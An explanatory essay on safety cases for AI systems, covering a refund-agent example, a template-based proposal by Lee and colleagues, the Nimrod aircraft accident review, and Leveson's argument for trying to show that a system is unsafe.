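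A safety case can include evidence that no single number captures, which makes it attractive for AI. It also shows which evidence an update affects. Suppose a shop claims that its refund agent can't pay out more than €500 a day, because the bank enforces the limit. This claim still holds if the shop changes the model. A second claim, that the agent sends fewer than 1% of refunds to the wrong customer, is based on tests of one version, so the shop has to check it again after a change.

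Lee and colleagues explain why the classical form doesn't fit AI well. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start from a specification, identify the hazards and show that the design controls them. The argument then changes little until the next redesign. With AI, developers often find hazards by testing the finished model, and there may be no certain right answer to compare its output with. They may then argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, but often nobody certified or even measured the old system. Even when the old error rate is known, matching it may not be enough. If clerks wrongly approved 3% of refunds, an agent that does the same is no worse than they were, but 3% may still be too high.

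Lee and colleagues propose building safety cases from reusable templates, updating them continually as new test results arrive, and having a government body or accredited third party check them. Their example is an AI system that evaluates government tenders. This approach may make safety cases more complete and easier to compare. But a template can't strengthen weak evidence, and it may make a weak argument look more professional.

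Critics raised this concern about safety cases long before safety cases were used for AI. In September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's recent safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work largely as paperwork.

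Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the safety case format itself encourages bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She wants them to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. Supporters of safety cases can reply that a good one includes the counter-evidence and that an independent reviewer should look for what is missing. However, the Nimrod aircraft's safety case failed even though it had an independent adviser.

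For an AI agent, following Leveson's advice could mean paying an outside team for each dangerous failure it finds, and giving the team the same tools, instructions and model version that the agent will use. If the team finds nothing, it may still have missed failures for lack of time or imagination. But its result is better evidence than the same number of hours of routine work without a failure, because the team looks for the frozen sensors and partial lists that routine work rarely contains.
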